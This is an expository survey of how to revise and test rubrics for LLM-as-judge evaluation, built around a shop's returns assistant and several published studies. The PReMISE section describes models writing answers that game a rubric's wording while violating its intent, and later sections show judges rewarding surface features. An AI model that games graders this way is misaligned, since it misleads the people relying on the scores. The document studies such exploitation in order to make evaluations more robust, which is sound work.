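To repair the criterion, someone could add "accept 'nine days left'", but that would help with very few customers. A more general proposal is "The answer gives the correct deadline for the return." A member of the returns team then spots two problems. The judge would have to look up the return period, and the assistant could earn credit for a guessed date when the customer never mentioned when the parcel came. The approved version deals with both:

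- Before: "The answer states that the customer has 30 days from delivery to return the item."
- After: "The answer gives the correct deadline for the return: 30 days from delivery, or a date or number of days left that follows from a delivery date in the conversation."
- Reason: Customers need to know how long they have. A correct date tells them this as well as the rule does, but without a known delivery date it is only a guess.

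The shop then scores another 120 labelled answers with both versions. Suppose the new wording corrects eight verdicts and makes one correct verdict wrong. An exact sign test on those nine changes gives p = 0.04, so the improvement is probably real. Someone should still read the newly wrong case, because it may be the first example of a new kind of error.

### The domain stage in OpenRS

Jia and colleagues used a similar procedure for the domain principles in OpenRS. They started with the refined general principles and a small set of labelled pairs from the domain. They compared the judge's verdicts with the human labels, looked for systematic failures, and added, deleted or modified principles to correct them. Each edit had to be an abstract, reusable principle, and the team tested the revised principles on held-out pairs from the domain. Experts periodically audited the proposed edits, settled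 ambiguous cases, and approved each revision before the team adopted it.

The domain was the Chinese preference set, which covers more than 40 kinds of request that call for different qualities. A good story needs a narrative voice, for example, while a good medical answer needs accurate facts and suitable warnings. Jia and colleagues saw no benefit from domain principles on the three other benchmarks, which mostly test correctness, safety and instruction-following, though they give no figures. They advise using the general principles by default and developing domain principles only where people's preferences vary a lot.

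Jia and colleagues had experts revise the domain rubrics because repeating the general search for every domain would take too many resources. Expert work also grows with the number of domains, however, and the two approaches can't be compared on this point because the paper reports neither the resources the search used nor the hours the experts worked. Its computing figures are for training a large assistant with OpenRS as the reward, which took about five days and used 128 GPUs for the judge alone. Jia and colleagues list expert labour as a limitation and hope to automate this stage too.

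The domain principles raised accuracy on the Chinese set from 80.9% to 82.3%. With about 1,200 pairs, that is a net gain of some 17 pairs. Whether 17 is convincing depends on how many verdicts changed in total, which Jia and colleagues do not report. A paired test, such as the sign test in the shop's example, ignores the pairs on which both versions were right or both were wrong:

| Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled | Net gain | p |
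|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 17 | less than 0.001 |
| 40 | 23 | 17 | 0.04 |
| 67 | 50 | 17 | 0.14 |

The gain is significant at the 5% level only if the domain principles changed no more than about 65 verdicts. If the accuracy figures exclude ties, the two versions may have been scored on different pairs, and the net gain may not be 17.

Two other issues call for caution. The pairs used in the domain stage, unlike those used in the general search, may have overlapped with the benchmark. Jia and colleagues do not rule this out. If some pairs came from the Chinese set, the revisers had already read part of the data used to test their rubrics. The team also marked obvious label errors in the Chinese set after checking them with several strong judge models and human reviewers. Such checks tend to find labels that differ from judge models' verdicts, so they could favour any system built on a judge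 model.

Jia and colleagues call their procedure reproducible. They released the refined meta-rubric, the evaluation scripts and the preference data for the benchmarks, which should let another team rerun the system and perhaps carry out the paired test. But they do not report the details that team would need to repeat the expert revision: how many experts took part, what qualified them, what instructions they received, how often they agreed, which domain pairs they studied, and which edits they rejected.

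### Criteria drift

The review procedure works best if experts already know what they want from an answer, but they often work this out partly by grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) named this effect criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them define the criteria.

EvalGen is a tool for building automatic checks. GPT-4 reads the prompt a developer is working on and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. For each criterion, GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks, either as Python code or as instructions for a judge model. Meanwhile, the developer grades sample outputs as good or bad, and for each criterion the tool picks the check that best matches those grades.

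Nine developers with experience building on language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. The suggested task was to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Six developers asked for suggested criteria straight away, one wrote a criterion first, and two began by grading outputs. They typically removed some of the suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own.

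Shankar and colleagues saw two kinds of drift, each in five of the nine developers. Some developers wanted new criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they had not expected, and some reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two developers began with a rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of these two also admitted to marking outputs as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

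Both developers who graded examples first found it useful, and one discovered rules that were not in the prompt. Another developer, who started with the criteria, regretted it and told the researchers that "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first."

Shankar and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully settle the criteria before judging outputs. Someone who writes the rule "the entities are proper nouns" has probably not thought about an output with two proper nouns and one ordinary word, and has to decide what the rule means when one appears. If the team has already fixed the rubric, reviewers must either apply a rule that its writer no longer agrees with or bend the rule without telling anyone.

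Changing the criteria also makes the earlier labels out of date. The shop could have its staff grade 20 answers with a provisional rubric, agree on the wording, and then regrade those 20 along with the rest. Otherwise the first 20 labels would follow a different standard from the later ones, and the judge would appear to make mistakes on whichever group did not match its rubric.

The study does not establish how long drift lasts. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would end it, because the criteria depend on the outputs and new outputs keep arriving. But their participants were developers, most of whom spent less than an hour on a task they had not chosen. An experienced returns clerk may have already seen most of the awkward cases, so the clerk's criteria may drift much less.

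A separate experiment suggests that people should choose the criteria. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic predecessor, on 100 product descriptions written by a model. Using criteria the researchers had chosen, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On notes from medical calls, both caught 33% of the bad ones, though EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five. However, members of the team had also labelled the outputs, so their criteria probably fit the labels better than an outsider's would have.

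Later studies have also found drift. For *MetricMate*, a 2025 paper about a similar tool, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues asked four software engineers and two doctoral students to write criteria for a hospital chatbot that records patients' symptoms. Each participant looked at a sample of 50 patient messages and replies. They began with criteria based on what they knew or expected, then added and changed some when the replies did not fit. They could easily point to a bad reply but struggled to explain what was wrong with it, so reviewers may need prompts, such as a better reply for comparison. The study is small, and none of its participants had medical expertise.

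### What experts, users and models notice

Drift can mean that people have learned something or that they have got used to what the model produces. The developers who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) raises this question.

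Five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users who had previously had help from a dietitian or a tutor took part in the study. For each of three requests in their field, participants first read only the prompt and wrote criteria for about ten minutes. They then read three answers from different AI models and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria and adding new ones. Five language models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, went through the same two stages.

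The experts' first criteria drew on knowledge that was not in the prompt. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian required the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. Lay users cared more about plain language, layout and cost. The models mostly wrote criteria that restated the request in general terms, such as "clear, actionable dietary advice".

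The dietitians and the models may have differed most in their criteria about asking follow-up questions. Before seeing any answers, each dietitian wrote an average of 2.6 such criteria, for example about asking for the person's diet history. The models wrote none, either before or after seeing answers. RubricBench's machine-written rubrics also lacked such criteria.

After seeing the answers, experts and lay users added criteria about what was wrong or missing. When one answer recommended potentially harmful diets, a dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling. The models tended to write criteria that described what the answers already contained, and some of these contradicted the experts. When a pupil asked for a hint, a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step, but a model wrote a criterion rewarding a breakdown of the next steps.

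All three groups' criteria also shifted towards features they had just seen. The dietitians had written no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but wrote an average of 4.2 each after reading the answers. Their average for criteria about follow-up questions fell to 0.6. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the answers narrowed the experts' attention. A simpler explanation for the drop is that the second count includes only new and revised criteria, and the dietitians had already written the ones about questions. A control group that took a second turn without seeing any answers would have helped separate the two explanations.

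Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs and return later, if the budget allows, to take time to look for errors and omissions. Lay users can contribute during ordinary usability tests, and models can draft basic checks from the prompt. Nobody has tested this workflow as a whole, and the study did not measure whether any group's criteria led to more accurate scores.

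An expert can follow this advice and still grade before the criteria are final, by writing a first list before seeing any answers, grading some, and then settling the wording. The first list also helps the team judge later changes. If a member of the returns team listed "asks for the delivery date" but wants to drop it after reading 50 answers that never ask, the team can discuss whether the requirement was unnecessary or whether the answers have lowered everyone's expectations.

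### Expert authors and a second expert

In law and finance, some benchmark builders have experts write everything. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark from the company Scale AI, had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The lawyers held law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. Each rubric has 10 to 30 criteria and went through several checks:

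1. The expert who wrote the prompt also wrote its rubric. For each criterion, the expert first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight within that level's range.
2. A second expert in the field reviewed and edited the work and gave the author feedback.
3. An automated check looked for breaches of the writing rules, such as criteria that tested two things or could not stand alone.
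4. Staff read a random sample for quality and correctness.
5. At the end, an independent expert marked each finished criterion "agree" or "disagree".

The practice of choosing a severity level before assigning a number is easy to copy. Reviewers at the shop can quickly agree that an invented term is a serious fault, though they may argue at length over whether it deserves -4 or -5.

The independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the finished criteria. Akyürek and colleagues present this as evidence that the rubrics are valid, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the experts only accepted or rejected criteria that others had already written, edited and checked. They might have written quite different criteria themselves, and accepting the existing ones does not show that none are missing. At this rate, a typical rubric of 16 or 17 criteria would still contain about one that the independent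 expert rejected.

Experts also agreed much less when they had to apply the criteria. On the answers to 101 tasks, the kappa between two experts was 0.589. GPT-4.1's average kappa with the same experts was 0.605, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 0.535. These figures are not directly comparable with the 93.9%, because only kappa corrects for chance agreement. Still, two lawyers can both approve a criterion and then disagree about whether an answer meets it. When the shop asks its experts to approve an edit, it should have each of them separately apply the new wording to a few answers, and treat the wording as unfinished if their verdicts differ.

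### Time saved and anchoring

Machine drafts should save experts time, but how much is uncertain. Tkachenko and colleagues expect reviewing a Rubricon rubric to take far less time than writing one. The PPT-Eval team spent about 150 hours correcting model-written rubrics, but we can't tell how much time the drafts saved without knowing how long the same people would have needed to write the rubrics themselves. Jia and colleagues, Shankar and colleagues, and Akyürek and colleagues did not compare how long experts took with and without a machine draft.

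A draft may also anchor reviewers, so that they keep too close to it. They may correct the wording of every criterion without asking what the list leaves out, or approve the list without reading it. EvalGen's users did read their drafts, since they deleted some of the suggestions, but they were thinking aloud while a researcher watched. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised that the suggestions matched what they wanted. One developer deleted a few, decided that the rest covered everything, and added nothing. The study cannot show whether the draft was complete or stopped this developer from thinking of anything else.

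The convergence that Szymanski and colleagues observed is the closest evidence of anchoring here, but it occurred among people who had seen sample answers, not draft criteria. Draft criteria might anchor reviewers more strongly, because they look like a finished version of the reviewer's own task.

The shop could test this directly. Suppose four members of staff work on 24 customer questions. Each of them writes criteria from scratch for 12 questions and revises a machine draft for the other 12, arranged so that every question gets two rubrics of each kind. Every draft contains one planted mistake, such as a criterion that rewards offering a courier pickup. The shop then compares three results:

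- how many minutes each rubric took, including any later corrections;
- how many of the planted mistakes the reviewers caught;
- how well a judge using each rubric matches labels from people who worked on neither kind.

The criteria that people wrote from scratch provide another measure. If both blind writers include a criterion for the delivery date, but the draft and its two reviewers omit it, the draft has probably anchored the reviewers. Four people reviewing 12 drafts each would see 48 planted mistakes. If they caught 36, the catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 85%. That is precise enough to distinguish careful reading from routine approval, although with only four people, the results would depend heavily on who took part.

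In daily work, the shop can use safeguards that take less time. Reviewers can write down their three most important criteria before they open the draft, which takes a few minutes and gives them something to compare it with. They can also give a short reason for each criterion they keep. The shop can still plant an occasional mistake, provided that it tells reviewers about the practice and removes the mistake afterwards. These safeguards help little if reviewers have to approve 40 criteria in a morning, so the shop should send them short lists and only the cases that need their knowledge.

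### When experts disagree

Experts who disagree about an edit may be arguing about a fact, the wording or what the shop should value. They can settle a factual question, such as whether the 30 days also apply to sale items, by checking the policy. If the answer depends on details missing from the case, the team should add them before asking again. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their experts to indicate the relevant jurisdiction in each question, partly to make the rubrics less subjective.

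Reviewers can agree on a criterion but interpret it differently. All participants in the EvalGen study had a criterion against hashtags. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the model to ignore the company, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hashtag symbol. Both received the same code, which only checked for the symbol, so it matched one person's grades but not the other's. An example in the criterion would have exposed the difference.

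Disagreements about values are harder to resolve because more evidence may not settle them. In the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, one participant wanted the hospital chatbot to get straight to the point and not waste time saying it was sorry that the patient felt unwell. Two others thought the same sentences showed empathy. One participant proposed settling such conflicts by prioritizing the criteria, though someone would still have to decide the priorities.

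Jia and colleagues had experts resolve ambiguous cases but did not explain what happened when the experts disagreed. A majority vote is simple, but the result depends on who was available for the review. The shop would do better to name one person for each kind of question. The returns manager can decide what the policy means, a lawyer what the assistant may promise, and the head of customer service how friendly it should sound. The assistant's developers can propose edits but should not have the final decision, because the scores measure their own work.

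The person who decides should hear the objections first, and the record of the change should include them. Suppose the head of customer service, against the advice of two colleagues, removes a criterion on empathy because customers want quick answers. If customers later complain about cold replies, the shop will know from the record that it made a choice and can reconsider it.

Some disagreement will remain, as it did among HealthBench's physicians. If experts still split on a criterion after the shop has rewritten it and decided its purpose, the shop can accept either verdict, leave the criterion out of the score, or keep it for human reviewers. Szymanski and colleagues found that participants sometimes left a criterion broad on purpose, to mark a point that people needed to discuss. "The answer treats an upset customer with tact" may be such a criterion, and rewriting it as a precise rule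 about apologies would make it easier for the judge to apply but less useful to the shop.

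## Testing whether a revised rubric measures what people value

The easiest way to test a revised rubric is to check whether several judge models agree with each other more often than they did under the old one, because this requires no human labels. But judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each give the right yes-or-no verdict on 80% of answers. They agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of answers if their mistakes are independent, and on all of them if they err on the same answers. A revision could therefore raise agreement from 68% to 100% without making either judge more accurate.

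The shop could easily have this problem with the wording "The answer gives a return period of 30 days". Every judge would apply it the same way and pass an answer that wrongly counts the 30 days from the order date.

### Rewriting the clauses that judges disagree about

In October 2026, Han and Kim tested whether disagreement among judges can guide the repair of a rubric without human labels. CalibratedRubric uses the same signal to drop criteria, but Han and Kim kept the disputed ones and rewrote them:

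1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into separate clauses. With HealthBench's criteria, which were already separate, this made 75.
2. Five judge models applied every clause to the development examples.
3. For each clause, software counted how often the ten possible pairs of judges gave different verdicts. It picked the most disputed clauses, up to half of those for each quality being scored and never more than five.
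4. The editor rewrote each chosen clause once, after reading the examples that had split the judges and the judges' reasons. Where possible, the new clause came with one or two pairs of examples, each with an answer that all five judges had passed and one that all five had failed.

Almost any edit that adds examples or detail might help a judge, so the experiment included a control version of each rubric. For the control, the same editor followed the same instructions to rewrite 23 clauses drawn at random from those the method had not chosen. The method's version also had 23 rewritten clauses.

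The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They scored three datasets that already had human labels. SummEval contains news summaries that three experts rated on four qualities, including coherence. HealthBench has physicians' verdicts, and USR has human ratings of chat replies that draw on supplied facts. Scoring everything with six versions of each rubric took 129,770 requests and cost about $237.

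Han and Kim decided in advance that a change in agreement among judges (Krippendorff's alpha) would count only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. The table shows what rewriting the disputed clauses changed, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Dataset | Agreement among judges, compared with the original | Agreement among judges, compared with the control | Agreement with people, compared with the original |
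|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, the judges clearly agreed more with each other, and the control edits did not produce the same gain. Disagreement was therefore a good way to find the clauses that the judges read differently. But the judges' combined scores came no closer to the experts' ratings.

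The other two datasets showed no effect that met the preset rules. On USR, agreement among judges rose by less than 0.05. On HealthBench, agreement with physicians seems to have fallen, but not significantly after correcting for nine comparisons (p = 0.155). The edits had little chance to change this result because they covered only 5 of HealthBench's 34 criteria and 15% of the test cases.

Rewriting the disputed clauses may even have been worse than rewriting random ones. Agreement with people was lower than in the control version by 0.022 on SummEval, 0.007 on HealthBench and 0.012 on USR, although all three intervals include zero, only just on SummEval and USR. Han and Kim plausibly suggest that when a clause has two possible readings, the editor has to choose one, and without human labels it has no evidence of which one the annotators had in mind. If it chooses the wrong reading and states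 it clearly, every judge makes the same mistake.

The experiment cannot rule out a small benefit, because the SummEval interval includes gains of up to 0.021 in agreement with the experts. Turning the original rubric into a list of clauses also seems to have lowered that agreement by about 0.02 before the editor rewrote anything, so the comparison with the original may hide some improvement from the rewriting. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, which may interpret an edit in the same way. The editor also had only one attempt at each clause.

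Disagreement among judges is still useful for finding unclear wording, as long as people then decide what the wording should mean. If judges disagree about whether "go to your account" is a good enough direction for starting a return, the shop should ask its returns staff before anyone rewrites the criterion.

### What judges have in common

Judges' scores can share a pattern that human scores lack. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, looked for this in 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five judge models rated every answer on three rubrics. Task quality asked whether the answer met requirements that a rater could check. The other two covered how acceptable the language was and whether the answer contained hallucinations (invented content). The table gives the average correlation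 between pairs of raters:

| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

Judges that agree with each other may still be unable to replace people. On language and hallucinations, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but a judge's correlation with a person was only 58% of the human level for language and 66% for hallucinations. On task quality, it was 88%.

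A common way to compare judges with people makes this gap look smaller. Researchers compare each judge with the average of three raters but compare the raters only with each other. This favors the judge, because averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings. On task quality, it would have raised the judges' correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between two people. Mukherjee and colleagues instead set one rater aside and compared both that rater and each judge with the average of the other two.

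They used the same target to test whether a bigger panel of judges would help. They report angles, which convert to correlations through r = cos θ. For language, one judge had a correlation of about 0.25 with the two-person average, a panel of five had 0.38, and a single person had 0.43. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges gives only 0.40, because averaging cancels the judges' separate errors but not the ones they share.

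For hallucinations, however, the same extrapolation gives 0.43, almost equal to the single person's 0.44, so the claim that no panel could match a person is weak there. On task quality, two judges were enough to match a person.

The size of the gap elsewhere is hard to predict. The difference between judge–judge and judge–human correlation was 0.227 for Bengali and 0.005 for Telugu, and only one of the rubrics had checkable requirements. The shop gives its staff and its judge the policy to check against, so its results for the criterion about invented terms may be closer to those for task quality, even though the criterion sounds like the hallucination rubric.

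These correlations do not show what the judges were rewarding. In examples of health advice, the judges seemed to reward medical completeness, while people also cared about cost and reassurance. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) argues that judges agree because they all reward surface features such as formatting, fluency and a confident tone.

In one example from Song and colleagues, a model had written an investment pitch for a tutoring company in China. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3, although a 2021 policy had banned the company's business model. The researchers then had the judges list relevant knowledge and their own likely biases before writing a rubric and scoring. Claude's score fell to 6.5, GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, and Gemini's score stayed at 9.9.

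Three judges scored 32 models' answers to 100 writing tasks at 11 levels of randomness, for a total of 105,600 evaluations in the study. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.72. Each model's average covers 100 tasks, so many of the disagreements cancel out. For the shop, judges who agree on which of two assistants is better may still disagree on whether a particular answer is good enough to send.

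Agreement among the judges fell under the procedure that asked for knowledge first, from 0.64 to 0.43 for one model's answers and from 0.67 to 0.53 for another's. Song and colleagues conclude that the earlier agreement was mostly shallow. A simpler explanation is that the judges were no longer scoring the same things, since each could write its own rubric. In a follow-up test, judges with separate rubrics had an average correlation of 0.24. Giving them the same five headings, such as content and style, raised it to 0.62, even though they still wrote their own criteria under each heading. Song and colleagues attribute 62% of the agreement to shared rubric structure, since (0.62 − 0.24)/0.62 is about 0.62.

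Other results are hard to reconcile. Under the same settings, agreement reportedly rose by 0.22 for education tasks and 0.27 for academic ones and fell by only 0.06 for literature, yet it fell by 0.18 overall. Most importantly, the study has no human labels, so it can't show which scores were more accurate. The tutoring example shows that judges can share a blind spot, but the study doesn't show how often they do.

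### Whether verdicts follow the answer and the criterion

A judge should change its verdict when the answer or the criterion changes in a way that matters. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B judge four models' answers on HealthBench, then trained a small classifier to predict the verdicts from the wording of each criterion, without seeing the answers. Its balanced accuracy, which weights passes and failures equally, was 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

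The judge may still have taken the answers into account. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and most answers will fail a criterion that requires an exact drug dose, whoever applies it. Some HealthBench criteria also appear in many conversations, so the classifier may have seen the same wording during training.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which the judge's verdict should reverse. In one, another model wrote two answers for the same criterion, one to satisfy it and one to violate it. The judge passed the good answer and failed the bad one in only 37.7% of the 493 pairs. It did the opposite in 17.8% and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. Overall, it passed 59% of the answers written to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it.

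In the other experiment, the answers stayed the same and a model reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed as expected for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. In most of the other cases, the judge marked both the original criterion and its reversal as unmet. Some of those verdicts may be correct. For example, if the shop reverses "tells the customer to start from the order page" to "tells the customer not to use the order page", an answer that never mentions the order page meets neither criterion.

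Both experiments used a single, small judge from 2024. Bagaria and colleagues say the problem is not the model's limited capacity, but they did not try a larger judge. The same model also performed badly on the customer-service cases used to test RubricForge. The rates probably don't apply to today's strongest judges. However, Han and Kim saw two much newer models pass an answer that plainly broke a criterion forbidding follow-up questions, so reversal is still worth testing.

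The shop can do this cheaply by taking 20 correct answers that state the 30-day rule and changing only "30" to "60". The verdict on the deadline should change from "met" to "unmet" every time. If it doesn't, the shop should find out why before paying staff to label a large test set.

### Four measures of a rubric

In PReMISE, Roy and colleagues combined several such tests and used the results to decide what to repair. They first drafted rubrics from four public sets of preference pairs, three labelled by people and one, UltraFeedback, by an AI model. For each of 1,000 pairs per set, a model listed 5 to 15 criteria on which the two answers differed. Software grouped similar criteria, and a model merged them only if no answer could score high on one and low on another. On one dataset, this reduced 3,151 criteria to 711. Only 40 of these combined at least ten of the original criteria, and software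 picked a varied set of 20 from them.

The audit then measures any rubric in four ways:

- **Structure.** Three models check whether each criterion covers one behaviour, is consistent, can be judged from the material supplied, is concrete enough to score, and has a clear scope. The maximum is 5.
- **Reliability.** The main measure is alpha among three judges. Other tests check whether a judge repeats its own verdicts and whether paraphrasing a criterion changes the scores.
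- **Fit to preferences.** A judge uses the rubric to choose between new pairs of answers, and the researchers count how often it picks the one labelled as better. They also check whether the criteria apply to typical prompts and measure different things.
- **Resistance to exploitation.** A model writes 500 answers per criterion that try to score well while violating its intent. The fooling rate is the share that score at least 7 out of 10 and that a second model, which does not see the scores, confirms as violations.

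Roy and colleagues compared their rubrics with those from five other methods. Inverse Constitutional AI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ derive criteria from preference data, while AgentEval starts from a description of the task.

| Rubric source | Structure (of 5) | Alpha among judges | Fooling rate | Accuracy on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
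| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 4.21 | 0.531 | 46.4% | 65.0% |

No source was best on every measure. Inverse Constitutional AI had the second-highest agreement among judges but was the easiest to exploit, while Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement and was the hardest to exploit.

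Auto-Rubric's high accuracy may come mostly from the judge's own ability to pick the better answer. On the one dataset where the researchers checked, Auto-Rubric's criteria applied to only 3% of prompts, against 58% for PReMISE. Criteria that rarely apply give an attacker little to exploit, but they also do little to guide the judge. In one setting, the judge Kimi K2.5 scored 70.5% with no rubric, which equalled the best result with one.

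### Two repairs and their costs

PReMISE's original criteria had the lowest accuracy because the method favoured criteria that often gave two answers different scores, whether or not the higher-scoring answer was the preferred one. Length is a typical example, because many pairs differ in length but the longer answer may be the preferred one only half the time.

The first repair keeps a criterion only if the preferred answer scores higher on it in a large enough share of pairs. This raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6% and brought PReMISE level with the other methods. It also lowered alpha from 0.531 to 0.499 and the structure score from 4.21 to 3.83. With the smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, the repaired rubric still did worse than no rubric.

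The shop should be careful with this repair, because the selection could remove the criterion on the deadline if staff often preferred friendly answers that gave the wrong deadline. Roy and colleagues state that PReMISE is not meant for rules that should override people's preferences, and the shop's returns policy is such a rule.

The other repair rewrites criteria to make them harder to exploit. A model reads cases that the judge wrongly passed or failed, together with some correct and borderline ones, and proposes edits of seven types. The examples here are for the shop:

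| Type of edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Say when the criterion applies | "Apply this if the customer asks how long they have" |
| Say what earns no credit | "Give no credit for a deadline based on a guessed delivery date" |
| Cap the score | "An answer that invents a term scores at most 3 out of 10" |
| Split the criterion | Judge the deadline and the directions separately |
| Replace an abstract quality with something visible | "Names the order page" instead of "is helpful" |
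| Add an example of a false pass | A polite answer that counts 30 days from the order date |
| Stop strengths from making up for a fault | "A friendly tone does not offset a wrong deadline" |

A rewritten criterion can have at most 150 words and at most two clauses against exploitation, and it cannot contain examples tied to a single topic. The system accepts an edit only if it lowers the fooling rate on development data without reducing reliability by more than a set amount. If no edit qualifies, the criterion stays as it was.

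When Roy and colleagues allowed no loss of reliability on the development data, the fooling rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0% and reliability (alpha) fell from 0.531 to 0.519. Alpha fell slightly on all four datasets in the final audit, although they describe the result as an improvement with no trade-off. When they ignored reliability, the fooling rate dropped to 29.9% and alpha to 0.488. Accuracy on preferences stayed at about 65% in both cases, so making the rubric harder to exploit did not make it better at predicting the preference labels.

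The repairs also overlap. Adding the rewriting step after selection by preference lowered the fooling rate only from 43.2% to about 38%, and alpha fell to about 0.47.

The fooling rates depend on how accurately the model confirms violations. Three people checked 42 high-scoring answers and found 19 violations. The model flagged 22 answers, including 16 of those 19, so about 73% of its flags were correct. Even at the lowest rate, three attempts in ten fooled the judge, and a stronger attacker might succeed more often.

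### An acceptance test for a revision

The shop can draw on these studies to decide whether to replace its old rubric with the revised one. Before anyone scores a held-out answer, it makes five decisions and writes them down.

Two staff members label each answer by responding to the question "Would you send this to the customer?", and a third decides when they disagree. The question does not mention the rubric, so the labels stay the same when the rubric is revised.

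The judge applies the old rubric, the revised rubric and a control. To make the control, the person who revised the criterion on deadlines spends the same amount of time rewording a criterion that had caused no trouble, the one on how to start a return, and adds about the same amount of text. If the control improves the verdicts as much as the revised rubric does, the gain probably came from extra detail in general.

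The 400 held-out answers each come from a different conversation. Staff would send 300 of them and reject 100. The share of bad answers is higher than in ordinary traffic because the shop needs enough of them to count the bad answers the judge wrongly passes.

The judge passes an answer if it gives the right deadline, says how to start a return and does not invent any terms. The main outcome is the share of answers on which the judge's verdict matches the staff's. Agreement among judges does not affect the decision.

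**The rule.** The shop accepts the revision only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Agreement with staff is at least five percentage points higher than with the old rubric, and the 95% interval for the gain excludes zero.
2. The revision also beats the control, with an interval that excludes zero.
3. It wrongly passes at most two more of the 100 bad answers than the old rubric does.
4. It is no easier to exploit. Someone who worked on neither version writes 50 answers against each, trying to satisfy its wording without helping the customer.

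Suppose the results are as follows:

| Version | Good answers wrongly failed (of 300) | Bad answers wrongly passed (of 100) | Agreement with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 48 | 12 | 85.0% |
| Control | 45 | 13 | 85.5% |
| Revised | 15 | 19 | 91.5% |

The revision corrects 36 of the old rubric's verdicts and spoils 10. If b is the number corrected, c the number spoiled and n the number of answers, the gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

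√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives a gain of 26/400, or 6.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 9.8. If the revision corrects 37 of the control's wrong verdicts but gets 13 of its correct ones wrong, it beats the control by 6 points, with an interval of 2.6 to 9.4. Exploitation attempts also succeed slightly less often against the revision, in 9 of 50 cases compared with 14 of 50 against the old version.

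But the revision wrongly passes seven more bad answers than the old rubric, so the shop rejects it. A single agreement figure would have hidden this problem, especially on ordinary traffic. If staff were willing to send 95% of the assistant's answers, agreement would have risen from 84% to 94% with the same error rates.

The shop then reads the newly passed answers and finds that most give a date a few days too late. An answer met the old criterion if it stated the 30-day rule. The revised criterion also accepts a date, so the judge has to do the arithmetic and sometimes gets it wrong. Several judges might well have agreed on these verdicts, because a date that is nearly right looks convincing.

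The repair is to have ordinary code calculate the deadline from the delivery date and give it to the judge. The shop cannot test this on the same 400 answers, because it has used some of them to design the change. They can join the development set, and the shop labels 400 new ones with the same mix:

| Version | Good answers wrongly failed (of 300) | Bad answers wrongly passed (of 100) | Agreement with staff |
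|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 45 | 13 | 85.5% |
| Control | 46 | 12 | 85.5% |
| Revised, with the calculated deadline | 16 | 10 | 93.5% |

Suppose that, compared with both the old rubric and the control, the new version corrects 40 wrong verdicts and makes 8 correct ones wrong. The gain is then 8 points in each comparison, with an interval of 4.7 to 11.3. If the new version is also no easier to exploit in a new round of 50 attempts per version, it meets all four conditions and the shop accepts it.

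There is still little evidence on false passes. If the new version corrects five of them and adds two, the rate falls by three points, with an interval from a fall of about eight to a rise of about two. The shop would need roughly 300 bad answers to measure that change to within three points.

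## Keeping records that let others reproduce and audit the scores

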